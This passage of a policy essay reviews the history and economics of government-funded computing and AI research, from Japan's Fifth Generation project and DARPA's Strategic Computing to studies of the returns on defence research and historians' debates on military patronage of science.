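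The rewritten software's speed on a standard computer gives a good idea of what had gone wrong. It made 3.7 million logical inferences a second on one machine from the American company DEC. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, puts the speed of ICOT's parallel prototypes at 100 million. About 27 of the DEC machines could have matched that speed if they had shared the work perfectly, and customers could also use them for other work, such as payroll.

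Tärnlund still called the research a "superb result" and ranked it with the best in the world. He and several other foreign evaluators worked on logic programming or related subjects, which the project had greatly boosted, so they were likely to be sympathetic, which makes their criticisms more convincing. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, Warren credits the project with a major scientific impact, but says MITI ran ten years of basic research as if it were industrial development, with fixed phases, milestones and hardware deliverables that left too little room to change direction.

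*R&D History of the FGCS Project* suggests the plan was more flexible. The project had three stages, and ICOT was to plan each one in detail only after seeing the results of the one before. Both descriptions can be true. ICOT could revise the next stage, but an institute founded on logic programming would have found it very hard to conclude halfway through that logic programming was the wrong approach.

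In *FGCS Assessment*, the French computer scientist Gilles Kahn (1992) thought that a shared purpose had helped researchers on Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project measure their progress. But he reminded his hosts that "Columbus did not look for America", and thought a shared purpose could also lead researchers to overlook an important problem outside it.

The project did better at training people. About 30 of its researchers moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993. A New York Times report from June 1992, reproduced by the economist Thayer Watkins, estimates that the project trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science. In *Report on FGCS Project*, another outside evaluator regrets the weak support from Japanese manufacturers but expects them to draw heavily on these skills in building parallel computers. A less ambitious programme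 might have trained the same engineers for less money.

### Britain's Alvey programme

Japan's announcement alarmed other governments. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, named after John Alvey of British Telecom, who chaired the committee that proposed it. The plan was to spend about £350 million over five years, with £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. The trade and defence ministries and the Science and Engineering Research Council provided the government's share. The government paid half of a company's costs and all of a university's.

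Alvey covered chip design, software engineering, ways for people to work with computers, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name that avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence", which Lighthill had discredited ten years earlier. Its managers funded many separate projects rather than the building of a single machine, and each project usually involved several companies and a university.

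Researchers at the universities of Sussex and Manchester evaluated the Alvey programme for the government. They found that it had produced good technical work and lasting collaboration, but had failed in its main economic goal of making British companies more competitive. Research grants could do little about that, because British computer firms also lacked customers, capital and managers who could turn a prototype into a product.

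The gain in collaboration was important. Treleaven writes in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that European companies and universities had very little contact before the Japanese project, even within one country. He considers the change in how governments organised research to be the project's main effect outside Japan.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which ran from 1983 to 1993, is the closest precedent for a joint agenda on AI. It cost $1 billion, about 60% of which went to industry. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is an unusually thorough history of the programme. DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its support before the historians had finished. They never got full access to the agency's records, and filled many of the gaps with material from former staff's garages and attics.

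The plan resembled a pyramid. Better chips would make faster computers possible, faster computers would run AI software, and the software would give machines the ability to see, understand speech and reason. DARPA intended to develop all the layers together. At the top were three applications, one for each service:

- The Army would get a vehicle that drove itself.
- The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate", software to help a pilot fly and fight.
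- The Navy would get a system to help commanders manage a battle.

The two men who launched the programme had different aims. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to build up general technology and see what it made possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, needed to persuade Congress and the services, so he insisted on specific applications with dates. The published plan included both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timeline. Both men left in 1985, and budget cuts followed in 1986 and 1987. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme in ten years.

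The software was supposed to depend on *expert systems*, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One of the best known, Stanford's MYCIN, helped doctors diagnose blood infections from a patient's symptoms. DARPA wanted a general expert system that any of the three services could fill with its own knowledge. The contractors never managed to combine the necessary parts, such as reasoning with uncertain information, into one program. A small change in knowledge or practice could also make an expert system obsolete.

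Computer vision also disappointed. The hardware could process millions of points in an image, but no program could reliably turn them into a description of the scene. DARPA cancelled the pilot's associate and the Army's vehicle, which needed computer vision to detect the road.

Other parts did well. Speech recognition and language software met or exceeded their 1983 goals, and the Navy received two useful planning systems. DART, a program for planning the movement of troops and equipment, helped the United States prepare for the 1991 Gulf War. A former director of the agency reportedly said that DART alone justified everything the agency had spent on AI, though he had an obvious interest in thinking so.

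Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme "failed for want of connection" because its managers could not make the separate pieces fit together. There was plenty of bad management, but the state of the science seems a better explanation, because speech and vision research had the same changes of manager and the same budget cuts, and only speech reached its goals. The commentator Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, similarly suggests that many of the goals were set too early. Roland and Shiman come close to this view when they compare the programme with Apollo. NASA's engineers mostly had to assemble components that existed or were within reach, whereas DARPA's researchers still had to invent theirs.

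By the early 1990s DARPA had replaced its goal of machine intelligence with computing speed, which it knew how to achieve. There was no public review of what the billion dollars had bought. Supporters of a new agenda should worry about this, because a sponsor can't learn much from a missed target it hides.

Networking was the most surprising omission. Robert Kahn had helped to design ARPANET, yet the official in charge of network research kept networking out of the programme until the late 1980s. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of the book, Bowen wonders what would have happened if DARPA had spent the money on networks instead of AI. While DARPA was paying for expert systems, Tim Berners-Lee was inventing the World Wide Web with almost no financial support.

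### How ordinary computers won

Like ICOT, American laboratories made the mistake of relying on special-purpose hardware. Many AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language for manipulating symbols, and ran them on expensive computers designed for it. DARPA bought these *Lisp machines* for its researchers, and several companies formed to make them. The market collapsed when firms such as Sun Microsystems began selling powerful general-purpose workstations.

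Suppose a special machine starts out five times as fast as an ordinary one, and ordinary machines double in speed every 18 months. The ordinary machine catches up in about three and a half years. The makers of the special machine can stay ahead only by releasing new models just as fast, and they have far fewer customers to pay for them. A ten-year plan to build a special computer was therefore very risky.

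DARPA had a better record with *massively parallel* computers, which divide a calculation among hundreds or thousands of processors. Its funding helped show that such machines could work when many engineers doubted they could. But they were hard to program and suited only some kinds of problem. In 1993 congressional auditors accused DARPA of paying too much attention to hardware while the software was still primitive. They also found that it had made no major purchases from rivals of its two favoured suppliers, Intel and Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the next year.

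Parallel computing eventually became essential to AI. The key processors were graphics chips, which had a mass market because of video games.

### Robot races

In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should operate without a crew by 2015. In 2004 DARPA went back to self-driving vehicles, this time offering a $1 million prize to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across about 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck after a little over seven miles.

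DARPA doubled the prize and held another race 19 months later. Five vehicles finished the 132-mile course, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules and avoid other cars. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon won.

The rules left the method entirely to the teams, so DARPA did not have to decide in advance whether cameras or laser scanners were better, or how much of the driving software should learn from data. Stanford's team relied heavily on machine learning, which had not been central to the plan for the Army's vehicle in 1983. The finish line also prevented the sort of argument that had ended the first speech programme.

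DARPA's $5.5 million in prize money was only part of what the robot vehicles cost, so comparing it with the $1 billion spent on Strategic Computing makes the prizes look more effective than they were. Universities, sponsors and volunteers supplied much of the money and labour, and DARPA also gave some of the 2007 teams development money. The entrants had much faster computers and better sensors than anyone had in the 1980s. Strategic Computing had also helped to prepare them. Carnegie Mellon's experience with robot vehicles went back to NavLab, a series of research vehicles that it developed with Strategic Computing money and kept going after DARPA cancelled the Army's vehicle.

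A prize works best when the knowledge mostly exists, many teams can afford to enter, and a judge can tell who has won. A prize would have done little for neural networks in 1975, because hardly anyone could have entered. A research contract can support people through years without a result. The yearly speech tests had some of the advantages of both, since DARPA paid the teams in advance but still judged their methods by common measurements.

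The military came nowhere near the goal of having a third of its combat vehicles drive themselves by 2015. The main benefit was civilian. In 2009 Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams to start the project that became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis.

### The assistant that became Siri

DARPA ran a more conventional programme at the same time. In 2003 it hired SRI to lead development of a software assistant that could organise a commander's meetings, messages and documents and learn from experience to do this better. The project, called CALO, lasted five years, cost about $150 million and involved more than 300 researchers at some two dozen universities and companies.

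SRI set up a company called Siri in 2007, co-founded by CALO's chief architect, Adam Cheyer. Apple bought the company in 2010 and put the assistant on its phones the next year. Siri was much less ambitious than the software DARPA had wanted. It could book a table or set a reminder, but it did not learn its user's job. At first it relied on speech recognition from Nuance, another SRI spin-off, so it also benefited from DARPA's decades of work on speech.

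The Army put some of CALO's learning software into a command system, but far more people used Siri, the phone assistant. The agenda clearly contributed to Siri by bringing the people and ideas together, but developing a military assistant may not have been the cheapest way to get a civilian one.

### Who paid for neural networks

Today's AI comes mainly from *neural networks*, a technique that was marginal in all these programmes. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Programmers show it examples instead of writing rules for it, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections to improve the network's answers. *Deep learning* uses neural networks with many layers.

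The Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for some of the first work on neural networks, including the perceptron, a simple network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented in 1958. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book on the mathematical limits of such networks. A perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections cannot even learn to tell whether exactly one of two switches is on. Roland and Shiman cite the writer Daniel Crevier's view that the book brought American neural-network research "to a virtual halt". DARPA gave most of its AI money to a few laboratories, including Minsky's, so the opinions of a handful of researchers strongly influenced the field.

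Networks with more layers could solve the switch problem, but researchers needed a good way to train them. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of *backpropagation*, which works backwards from an error in the answer to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. ONR and the System Development Foundation helped pay for their work. The foundation was a private body whose money came from the sale of SDC, the company that had written the software for SAGE. Air-defence contracts therefore indirectly helped neural network research, which no official could have planned.

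The National Science Foundation also supported Hinton while he was at Carnegie Mellon. He moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked depending on military money, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (now CIFAR) supported him there. In 2004 CIFAR started a small programme on neural networks under his direction, when most AI researchers had lost interest in them. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two other leading figures in deep learning, took part. Companies also contributed, including Bell Labs, where LeCun and his colleagues had developed networks that read handwritten numbers on cheques.

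The official programmes gave some attention to neural networks. DARPA commissioned a large study of them in 1987 and then funded a modest programme. Strategic Computing helped to pay for a network at Carnegie Mellon that learned to steer a NavLab van from pictures of the road. According to Roland and Shiman, though, interest in neural networks had faded before the programme ended. Japan came closest to putting them on a national agenda. Its Real World Computing programme, which followed the Fifth Generation in 1992, included them among several lines of research.

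None of these governments foresaw deep learning as it developed. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network they had trained on two gaming graphics cards, using more than a million labelled pictures, most of them from the internet. An official in 1983 could not have predicted this combination of method, hardware and data, but neither could most AI researchers, so the failure was hardly unique to governments.

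Small grants look wise in this story because it is about an idea that succeeded. ONR, the National Science Foundation and CIFAR also paid for many ideas that led nowhere. But those grants cost little, and nobody had to win an argument about the future of computing before making them. In 2021, NSCAI proposed giving researchers five-year awards for their own ideas, outside its list of priorities. That is the part of its plan most likely to protect the next unfashionable method.

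## What defence research returned to the wider economy

A government considering more research funding needs to know what the average dollar spent on defence research returned, including the money spent on Lisp machines as well as on ARPANET. Economists have made several careful attempts to estimate this.

It is difficult to measure what defence research returned to the wider economy because governments tend to give research money to strong laboratories in promising fields, which would probably have done well anyway. If electronics firms near Boston grew quickly after the war, the contracts may have caused the growth, or officials may have chosen firms that were about to grow. To tell which happened, economists have to find a change in funding that had little to do with the recipients' prospects. Such a change can come from a war, the launch of a Soviet satellite or the cut-off score in a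 grant competition.

### Local growth after the war and the space race

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used records of every invention from OSRD's wartime contracts to compare American counties and fields of technology that received a lot of OSRD money with those that received little, and American patents with foreign ones. By 1970, American patenting in the fields OSRD had supported was more than 50% higher than in Britain and France, according to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), which summarises an earlier version of the study.

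In the places and fields that received the most money from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), patenting rose during the war, returned to its old level when the war ended, and then began a long rise. Counties with twice as many OSRD patents in the 1940s had 60% to 65% more employment in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s. Gross and Sampat attribute the lasting growth to clustering, in which engineers, universities and new firms attract more of the same.

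These clusters grew mostly in counties that were already inventing in the same fields before the war, as one would expect, since OSRD looked for contractors who could deliver quickly. Some of the same places also received later military contracts, as MIT did for Whirlwind and SAGE, so it is hard to say how much growth the wartime money would have produced alone. A cluster can also grow partly by attracting people who would have invented things elsewhere. The local figures are strong evidence that research contracts can change where a country invents and what it invents, but weaker evidence that the country as a whole became richer.

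Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, tried to answer that larger question for the space race. NASA was a civilian agency, but its work in the 1960s resembled defence research because it competed with the Soviet Union, worked to deadlines and used large engineering contractors. Kantor and Whalley tracked NASA's spending on contractors and the growth of manufacturing from 1947 to 1992. To isolate the effect of the spending, they used declassified CIA documents to identify which industries in which counties already specialised in space technology before the race began, as the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* explains. A county whose factories made guidance equipment in 1956 was likely to get NASA money because of later Soviet actions, whatever the state of its own economy.

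Manufacturing output, employment and investment rose in the space-related industries of these counties. Workers moved in from elsewhere, but too few for the local gains to have come entirely at other places' expense. Even so, Kantor and Whalley found that the programme's economic effects were modest. Kantor told Florida State University (2026) that the economic outcomes were "far more targeted and mission-driven than people often assume".

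### Private research drawn in or displaced

If a government pays for research that a company was going to do anyway, the company can spend its own money on something else. Economists call this *crowding out*. Public money can also lead a company to spend more of its own money on research, which economists call *crowding in*. This can happen when public money pays for a laboratory that makes further projects cheaper, or brings a technology close enough to working that the company wants to finish it.

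In *The intellectual spoils of war?*, Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti (2023) looked for both effects in data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual firms in France. A government may support an industry that is already growing or rescue one that is failing, so simply comparing industries with more and less public money would be misleading. Instead, they used changes in defence research that they could predict from national military budgets and each industry's usual share of them. When a country rearms, usually because of a foreign threat, aerospace gets more research money than food processing. Economists call such an outside source of variation an *instrumental variable*.

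"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, privately funded research there rose by 5% to 6%, an effect known as crowding in. Research in the same industry in other countries also increased, and the extra private research raised productivity.

In a hypothetical aerospace industry, the government pays for $2 billion of research a year, all of it for defence, and companies pay for another $2 billion. A 10% rise in defence research would cost the government $200 million. Private research would rise by 5% to 6%, or $100 million to $120 million, so each extra public dollar would bring in 50 to 60 cents of private research. If only half of the government's $2 billion were for defence, a 10% rise in defence research would cost $100 million and raise total government funding by 5%. Private research would rise by $50 million to $60 million.

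The actual amounts vary widely between countries. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank, reported from an earlier version of the study that a dollar of American defence research brought in almost 52 cents of private research, while a euro of French defence research brought in 10 cents. The percentages are averages, and the money they imply depends on how much companies in each country and industry already spend on research.

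European evidence also suggests that defence research crowds in private research, but after a long delay. In *The impact of public defence R&D spending on private R&D spending*, Kraemer, Tomasone and Calò studied European and other OECD countries, excluding the United States, over at least 30 years each. Private research hardly changed at first, then grew, and peaked about nine years after the increase in defence research. The response was stronger in countries that were already good at innovation. The economists assume a one-off increase worth 1% of GDP, far more than these countries have been spending on defence research. They also assume that governments set defence research budgets for non-economic reasons, an assumption they accept may need more work.

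Military research budgets often rise along with orders for weapons, which makes all these results harder to interpret. A company may put its own money into a radar project because the government's research contract made the work easier, or because it hopes to sell a thousand radars.

In *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, Belenzon and Cioaca (2025) think the sales matter a great deal. They matched $4.2 trillion of contracts from all federal agencies to publicly traded American companies, and found that companies which received government research contracts invested more in their own scientific research. They say many of these contracts carry an unwritten promise that a company which shows it has the best technology will get the production contract without competing for it. This is looser than a guaranteed purchase, but it gives a company a similar reason to invest.

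To test this explanation, the researchers worked out in theory when a government should combine research and production in one deal. This works best for early-stage research by a company that can also manufacture the result, because the company will then pay for part of the research itself. The contract data fitted these predictions. An earlier version of the study, Belenzon and Cioaca's *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, also found that the effect weakened over time as agencies increasingly awarded research and production separately. One would expect this if companies had been investing to win orders, but much else about American companies changed over the same period. The study also leaves out companies without publicly traded shares, which include most start-ups.

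If Belenzon and Cioaca are right, a research contract that only repays costs will attract less private money than the historical averages suggest. The Pentagon's prototype agreements can lead straight to production, which partly restores the old link between research and production. But the government then gives up some competition just when it is about to spend the most.

### More private research without more productivity

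A country can do more research without getting much richer. The study that bears most directly on this is *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023, last revised December 2025). Fieldhouse and Mertens collected the research budgets Congress had approved since 1947 for the Pentagon, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, and identified 257 large changes. They read presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each one. They set aside 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as extra money for medical research in the 2009 stimulus. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as building missile submarines or reducing deaths from cancer.

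They estimated, for each quarter of the 15 years after a change, how far business productivity had moved from the level expected from earlier trends in productivity, research spending and share prices. Productivity here means *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the amounts of labour and equipment do not explain. If a factory makes 2% more with the same workers and machines, its productivity has risen by 2%.

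Non-defence research brought high economic returns. Fieldhouse and Mertens treat research as a stock that builds up with spending and loses value with age. A funding increase that raised the government's stock by 1% barely changed productivity for several years, but had raised it by about 0.2% after 15 years. Some of that rise came from schools, roads and other public works that state and local governments built in the same period. The direct effect of the research, excluding those projects, was about 0.11%.

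This small percentage implies a large return. The government's stock of research is worth about 6% of GDP, so increasing it by 1% costs 0.06% of GDP. If output then rises by 0.11%, the annual gain is about 1.8 times the investment, before subtracting the roughly 16% of its value that research loses each year. Their estimates of the return range from 140% to 210%. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2026) argue in a companion article, *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, that such figures broadly agree with other evidence on what research is worth to society. The precision of the estimates depends on the big budget changes of the late 1950s and early 1960s. Without those years, the result is only marginally significant.

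They found no reliable long-run gain from defence research. In their main estimates, productivity rose between about two and eight years after a funding increase and then declined, though the decline could easily be chance. Their estimates of the direct effect of a 1% larger stock of defence research on productivity range from a loss of 0.13% to a gain of 0.20%, all with margins of error so wide that they draw no conclusion about even the direction of the effect.

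For a while, defence research drew in more private money than non-defence research did. For every dollar that an increase in funding added to the stock of defence research, the private research stock grew by up to 85 cents after about five years. For non-defence research, the peak was 20 cents. The private response to defence money then reversed, and the private stock eventually fell as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been.

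There are several ways to explain how defence research could raise private research for a time and still leave so little trace in productivity.

Much of the money for defence research goes on work that has only one use. When defence funding rose, up to 66 cents of each extra dollar went on development. When non-defence funding rose, up to 32 cents went on basic research, and the increase in spending on basic research lasted. A test of whether a missile's fins survive at high speed may cost as much as years of work on the physics of airflow, but other companies learn much less from it, and secrecy can stop them learning anything.

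Companies may also spend their own money mainly to win military orders. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that for each dollar added to the stock of defence research, the stock of military equipment rose by up to $1.88. If a company pays for half the research on a better torpedo, private research spending rises, but the benefit is mainly military. The torpedo may be worth a great deal to the Navy, but business productivity does not measure the value of preventing a war.

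An industry can also gain at another's expense. If aerospace companies hire engineers away from car makers, research and productivity may rise in aerospace while the quality of cars falls. Van Reenen and colleagues compared industries and firms, so their method would detect the gain more easily than the loss. Fieldhouse and Mertens measured the whole economy, where the two would partly cancel out. The two studies therefore conflict less than their main results suggest, though neither shows how much of the difference comes from such shifts between industries.

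For computing, the most important explanation may be the delay before research pays off. ARPA's network began operating in 1969, but most businesses did not use the internet until the second half of the 1990s. A study that follows each funding change for 15 years would miss nearly all of the benefit to those businesses. Fieldhouse and Mertens acknowledge that defence research may take longer to pay off. They also say that wartime research may help explain the rapid productivity growth of the 1950s, but they cannot test this because their budget data begin after the war. When they calculate that government research produced about a fifth of American productivity growth since the war, they assume that defence research contributed nothing, although their own estimates cannot rule out a substantial contribution.

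Fieldhouse and Mertens's results also differ from Kantor and Whalley's on the space race, though neither result is strong enough to overturn the other. When Fieldhouse and Mertens used only changes in NASA's budget, they found that productivity eventually rose by about as much as it did for non-defence research in general. Kantor and Whalley compared places and industries with different ties to the space programme, so they would miss a benefit that reached every county equally, such as better weather forecasts. Fieldhouse and Mertens could detect such a benefit, but their estimate rests on a few very large budget changes in a period when many other things were affecting the American economy.

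### Topics set by the Air Force and topics left open

All these studies examine the effects of research money, and provide little evidence about who should choose the problems. The best evidence on that question comes from a US Air Force programme that gives research awards to small businesses. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compares two types of competition that the Air Force ran at the same time. In a conventional competition, the Air Force specified what it wanted, for example a sensor that could detect cracks in a particular type of engine. In an open competition, firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use.

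The economists compared firms that had just won with firms in the same competition that had just missed, a method called *regression discontinuity*. A comparison of all winners with all losers would mostly reflect how good the firms already were. Suppose the Air Force funds every proposal that scores 80 or more. A firm with 81 is probably not much better than a firm with 79, so a large difference in what happens to them later is probably due to the award.

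The working-paper version of *Opening up Military Innovation* measures success by later defence contracts outside the small-business programme, venture capital and patents. Firms that won open awards did better commercially and in getting the military to adopt their technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology but produced more lock-in, with winners tending to return to the same programme for more awards.

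This is a serious objection to having officials write detailed specifications for research, but a weaker one to a research agenda of the kind that OSRD or Licklider used. OSRD left the method open, whereas a conventional Air Force topic describes the product. The open and conventional competitions may also have attracted different firms with different ideas, and comparing firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost within each competition does not remove that difference.

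The measures of success suit some research better than others. A small firm with a clever drone camera can attract venture capital and win a defence contract within a few years. A firm that finds a better way to test whether an AI model is safe might publish it and help others but attract no investors. NSCAI wanted the government to pay for research that the market neglects, so an agenda could succeed and still attract little venture capital. Military adoption is a fairer test, and the open awards did better on that too.

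An agency could draw a fairly narrow lesson from this. It could ask for AI systems that keep working when an enemy feeds them false data, and let companies suggest how to build them. It should be much more reluctant to specify the software, and it should reserve some money for proposals on problems no official has thought of.

### How much of this applies to AI

The estimates of crowding in are the hardest to apply to AI, because AI companies already spend so much. Suppose the government was funding $2 billion of AI research and increased that by 10%, or $200 million. If private research rose from its 2023 level of $65 billion by the 5% to 6% that Van Reenen and colleagues found, companies would add between $3.3 billion and $3.9 billion. It is unrealistic to expect that much from $200 million. The 5% to 6% is an average from industries with a very different balance of public and private money,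 so it doesn't apply at this ratio.

A more realistic worry is that a company with plenty of capital could take a government contract for work it had already planned and carry on as before. The contract would then add very little research, even if the work was excellent. Officials could guard against this by asking what a company was already spending on a problem before agreeing to fund it.

Belenzon and Cioaca's finding should apply to AI companies only if the orders are large enough. A missile maker will fund its own research to win a production contract because it has few other customers. A frontier AI company earns most of its money from other customers, so the Pentagon would have to offer a very large order or ask for something close to what the company already wants to build.

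Wartime funding was also large enough to redirect research. OSRD more than doubled the government's previous spending on science, according to NBER, so a few contracts could change what a whole university department did. No plausible public programme would have that effect on the largest AI companies today, though one might on universities and small firms that cannot afford enough computing power.

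The results on non-defence research may be more useful to a government than anything in the defence studies. Fieldhouse and Mertens think the high returns come partly from basic research and from agencies that deliberately spread what they learn. If so, a government that wants AI research to benefit the wider economy should fund work that others can read and reuse, and it has no particular reason to do so through the Pentagon. However, the benefits took years to appear. After an increase in non-defence funding, the number of new doctorates in science and engineering took about ten years to rise by more than 1%, and the productivity gains took 8 to 15 years, so a four-year research agreement could end long before anyone knew what it had returned.

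## How defence money affected the choice of questions and open publication

Economists can estimate the returns on defence research, but their data can't include the research that nobody did because the money and students had gone elsewhere. Historians of science have argued about this lost research since the 1980s, mostly in physics and oceanography, where the armed services were the main funders for decades. Their debate is relevant to a joint AI agenda because an agency that brings its own problems into a field may crowd out others, and may object when researchers want to publish.

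### Postwar physics

The military supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in the United States in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to figures from the historian Paul Forman that Kaiser (2020) cites in *Physics in the 20th Century*. Percentages this high probably include money from the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that made nuclear weapons. Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, names the Commission and the Pentagon as the main sources of a federal research budget that was about $1 billion a year by the late 1940s. Phelps and Pollard (1956) wrote in *Physics, physicists, and security* that American physicists had spent a high proportion of their working hours over the previous 15 years on matters connected with national security.

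Forman set out the case against this patronage in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987). He thought that physicists had turned from understanding nature towards techniques for controlling it, and that the armed services had gained more from the arrangement than the physicists had. Physicists of the period liked to think that they were using the services, by spending money meant for weapons on whatever interested them. In his view, they could keep believing in their independence because nobody had ordered them to change.

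One of his main examples was the maser, which amplifies microwaves by making excited molecules release their energy in step and was the forerunner of the laser. Charles Townes had worked on radar during the war, and all three services funded his laboratory at Columbia University. The Navy wanted sources of very short radio waves and had him chair a committee on them. He thought of the maser in 1951, while in Washington for one of the committee's meetings. No officer had asked for a maser, but it addressed the problem the Navy had given him. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) later asked him to organise a conference on such devices. It took place in 1959 under the title "Quantum Electronics", which became the name of the field.

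Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, answered Forman in 1990. He argued that calling postwar physics distorted assumes there was a true course it would have followed on its own, and that no such course exists. Physics is what physicists do, he reasoned, and after 1945 they did it in a country that relied on them for its defence. Many of them also advised the government on weapons, so they were hardly innocent victims of defence funding.

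Kevles is right that nobody can observe how physics would have developed without a patron. The foundations and companies that paid for it before the war had preferences too. Defence agencies also supported subjects with no obvious use in weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission built particle accelerators, and the Air Force had a research group on general relativity from 1956 until the early 1970s, when Congress's demand for military relevance made such work hard to defend. The linguist Noam Chomsky, who opposed the Vietnam War while working in a military-funded laboratory at MIT, says in an interview quoted in *Department of Defense R&D in the University*, "The military didn't care what you were doing." He thinks the Pentagon was simply a convenient channel for industrial policy.

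But a sponsor can change a field without caring what any one researcher does. If a university has ten paid places for students of microwaves and one for students of turbulence, most students will learn about microwaves. Forman's argument is easiest to defend as a claim about how many physicists worked on each subject. It doesn't follow that the neglected subjects would have turned out better, and historians have not settled the matter. Nearly 25 years after the Soviet Union collapsed, an essay in Berfrois described scholars still trading barbs over Forman's word "distorting".

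### The ocean as the Navy saw it

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, asks in *Science on a Mission* (2021) what oceanographers learned with the Navy's money and what they failed to learn.

The Navy needed to find enemy submarines and hide its own. Both jobs depend on how sound travels through water, where its speed varies with temperature, saltiness and pressure. Sound bends towards water where it travels more slowly. Much of the ocean has a layer, often over half a mile down, where sound is slowest, and a low-pitched noise that enters this layer can travel for thousands of miles. The Navy therefore needed measurements from the surface to the bottom, and it paid for many of them at Scripps in California, Woods Hole in Massachusetts and Lamont in New York.

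According to Oreskes, the research this money paid for taught oceanographers a great deal about the ocean as a medium for sound and submarines, but much less about it as a habitat for animals. The gap became embarrassing in the 1990s, when Walter Munk of Scripps wanted to measure global warming by timing loud sounds across the Pacific, since sound travels faster in warmer water. Opponents asked what the noise would do to whales, and oceanographers had little evidence to offer despite half a century of research on underwater sound.

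Secrecy also slowed geology. The Navy classified detailed charts of the sea floor, so Bruce Heezen and Marie Tharp of Lamont published their Atlantic survey in the 1950s as a drawing of the landscape instead of a contour map. Harry Hess, a Princeton geologist and naval reserve officer, had studied movements of the earth's crust under the sea since the 1930s, but he did not publish his theory of sea-floor spreading until 1962. Oreskes attributes part of the delay to classification.

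Naval equipment also made possible a major discovery in biology. In 1977 geologists took Alvin, a small research submarine the Navy had paid for, to a volcanic ridge near the Galápagos Islands and found animals around hot springs living on chemical energy instead of sunlight. The National Science Foundation supported the expedition, and it helped to have a second funder whose interests differed from the Navy's.

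Oreskes's evidence on secrecy seems stronger than her evidence on neglected research. Historians can find out which charts the Navy withheld and who wanted them, but not how much marine biology a civilian patron would have funded. Oceanography was a small field before the war and might have stayed small without the Navy.

### Seismology and materials science

Seismology stayed small until the military needed it. In the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, but neither could reliably tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so every recording station should first register a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations first register a pull. To compare the two, seismologists needed many stations with matching instruments, which they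 didn't have.

The historian Kai-Henrik Barth finds in *The Politics of Seismology* (2003) that funding for seismology rose about thirtyfold between 1959 and 1961. Vela Uniform, ARPA's programme for detecting underground nuclear tests, spent some of the money on a network of about 120 stations in some 60 countries, all with the same equipment. A civilian agency ran the network and supplied copies of the records to any scientist who wanted them. In 1967 Lynn Sykes of Lamont used the records to show that the rock on either side of certain faults in the ocean floor moved as the new theory of sea-floor spreading predicted. The records thus helped to confirm a theory that the Navy may have delayed by keeping its charts secret.

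The Navy could only lose by showing its charts to other navies, but ARPA had two reasons to share its data. It needed foreign governments to host its instruments, and an accusation that Moscow had broken a treaty would have carried little weight if other countries could not check it.

In materials science, ARPA mostly paid to expand research capacity. Designers of missiles and reactors needed materials that could survive extreme heat and stress, but universities divided the relevant knowledge among departments of physics, chemistry and metallurgy. In 1960 ARPA signed long-term contracts with Cornell, Northwestern and the University of Pennsylvania for laboratories where these departments could share expensive instruments. It later extended the scheme to 12 universities, and the National Science Foundation took it over in 1972. Because ARPA wanted more trained people and a better general understanding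 of materials, it let the universities choose most projects.

These are the best examples of a civilian science growing because of military need. In each case, the sponsor either asked for something broad or needed outsiders to trust the results. Most work on a particular weapon meets neither condition.

### Stanford, MIT and the protests of 1969

Defence money also changed universities. Stanford's income from government contracts and grants rose from less than $2 million in 1951 to $8.3 million in 1960, according to Fang's *Silicon Valley Goes To War*. Frederick Terman, the engineering dean who became provost, deliberately sought this money. It paid for research and teaching without needing a quick commercial return, and it made Stanford a major supplier of scientists for defence projects. Companies followed, including Lockheed, which opened a missile and satellite division in nearby Sunnyvale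 in 1956 and became the county's largest employer.

The historian Rebecca Lowen called Stanford a "cold war university" and describes administrators who came to value departments for the outside money they could attract. Another historian, Stuart Leslie, studied Stanford and MIT. *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) summarises him as arguing that military priorities all but guaranteed that research would take directions a more traditional university would not have chosen. Kevles's objection applies here too, because the traditional university had far less money and would have done far less research of any kind.

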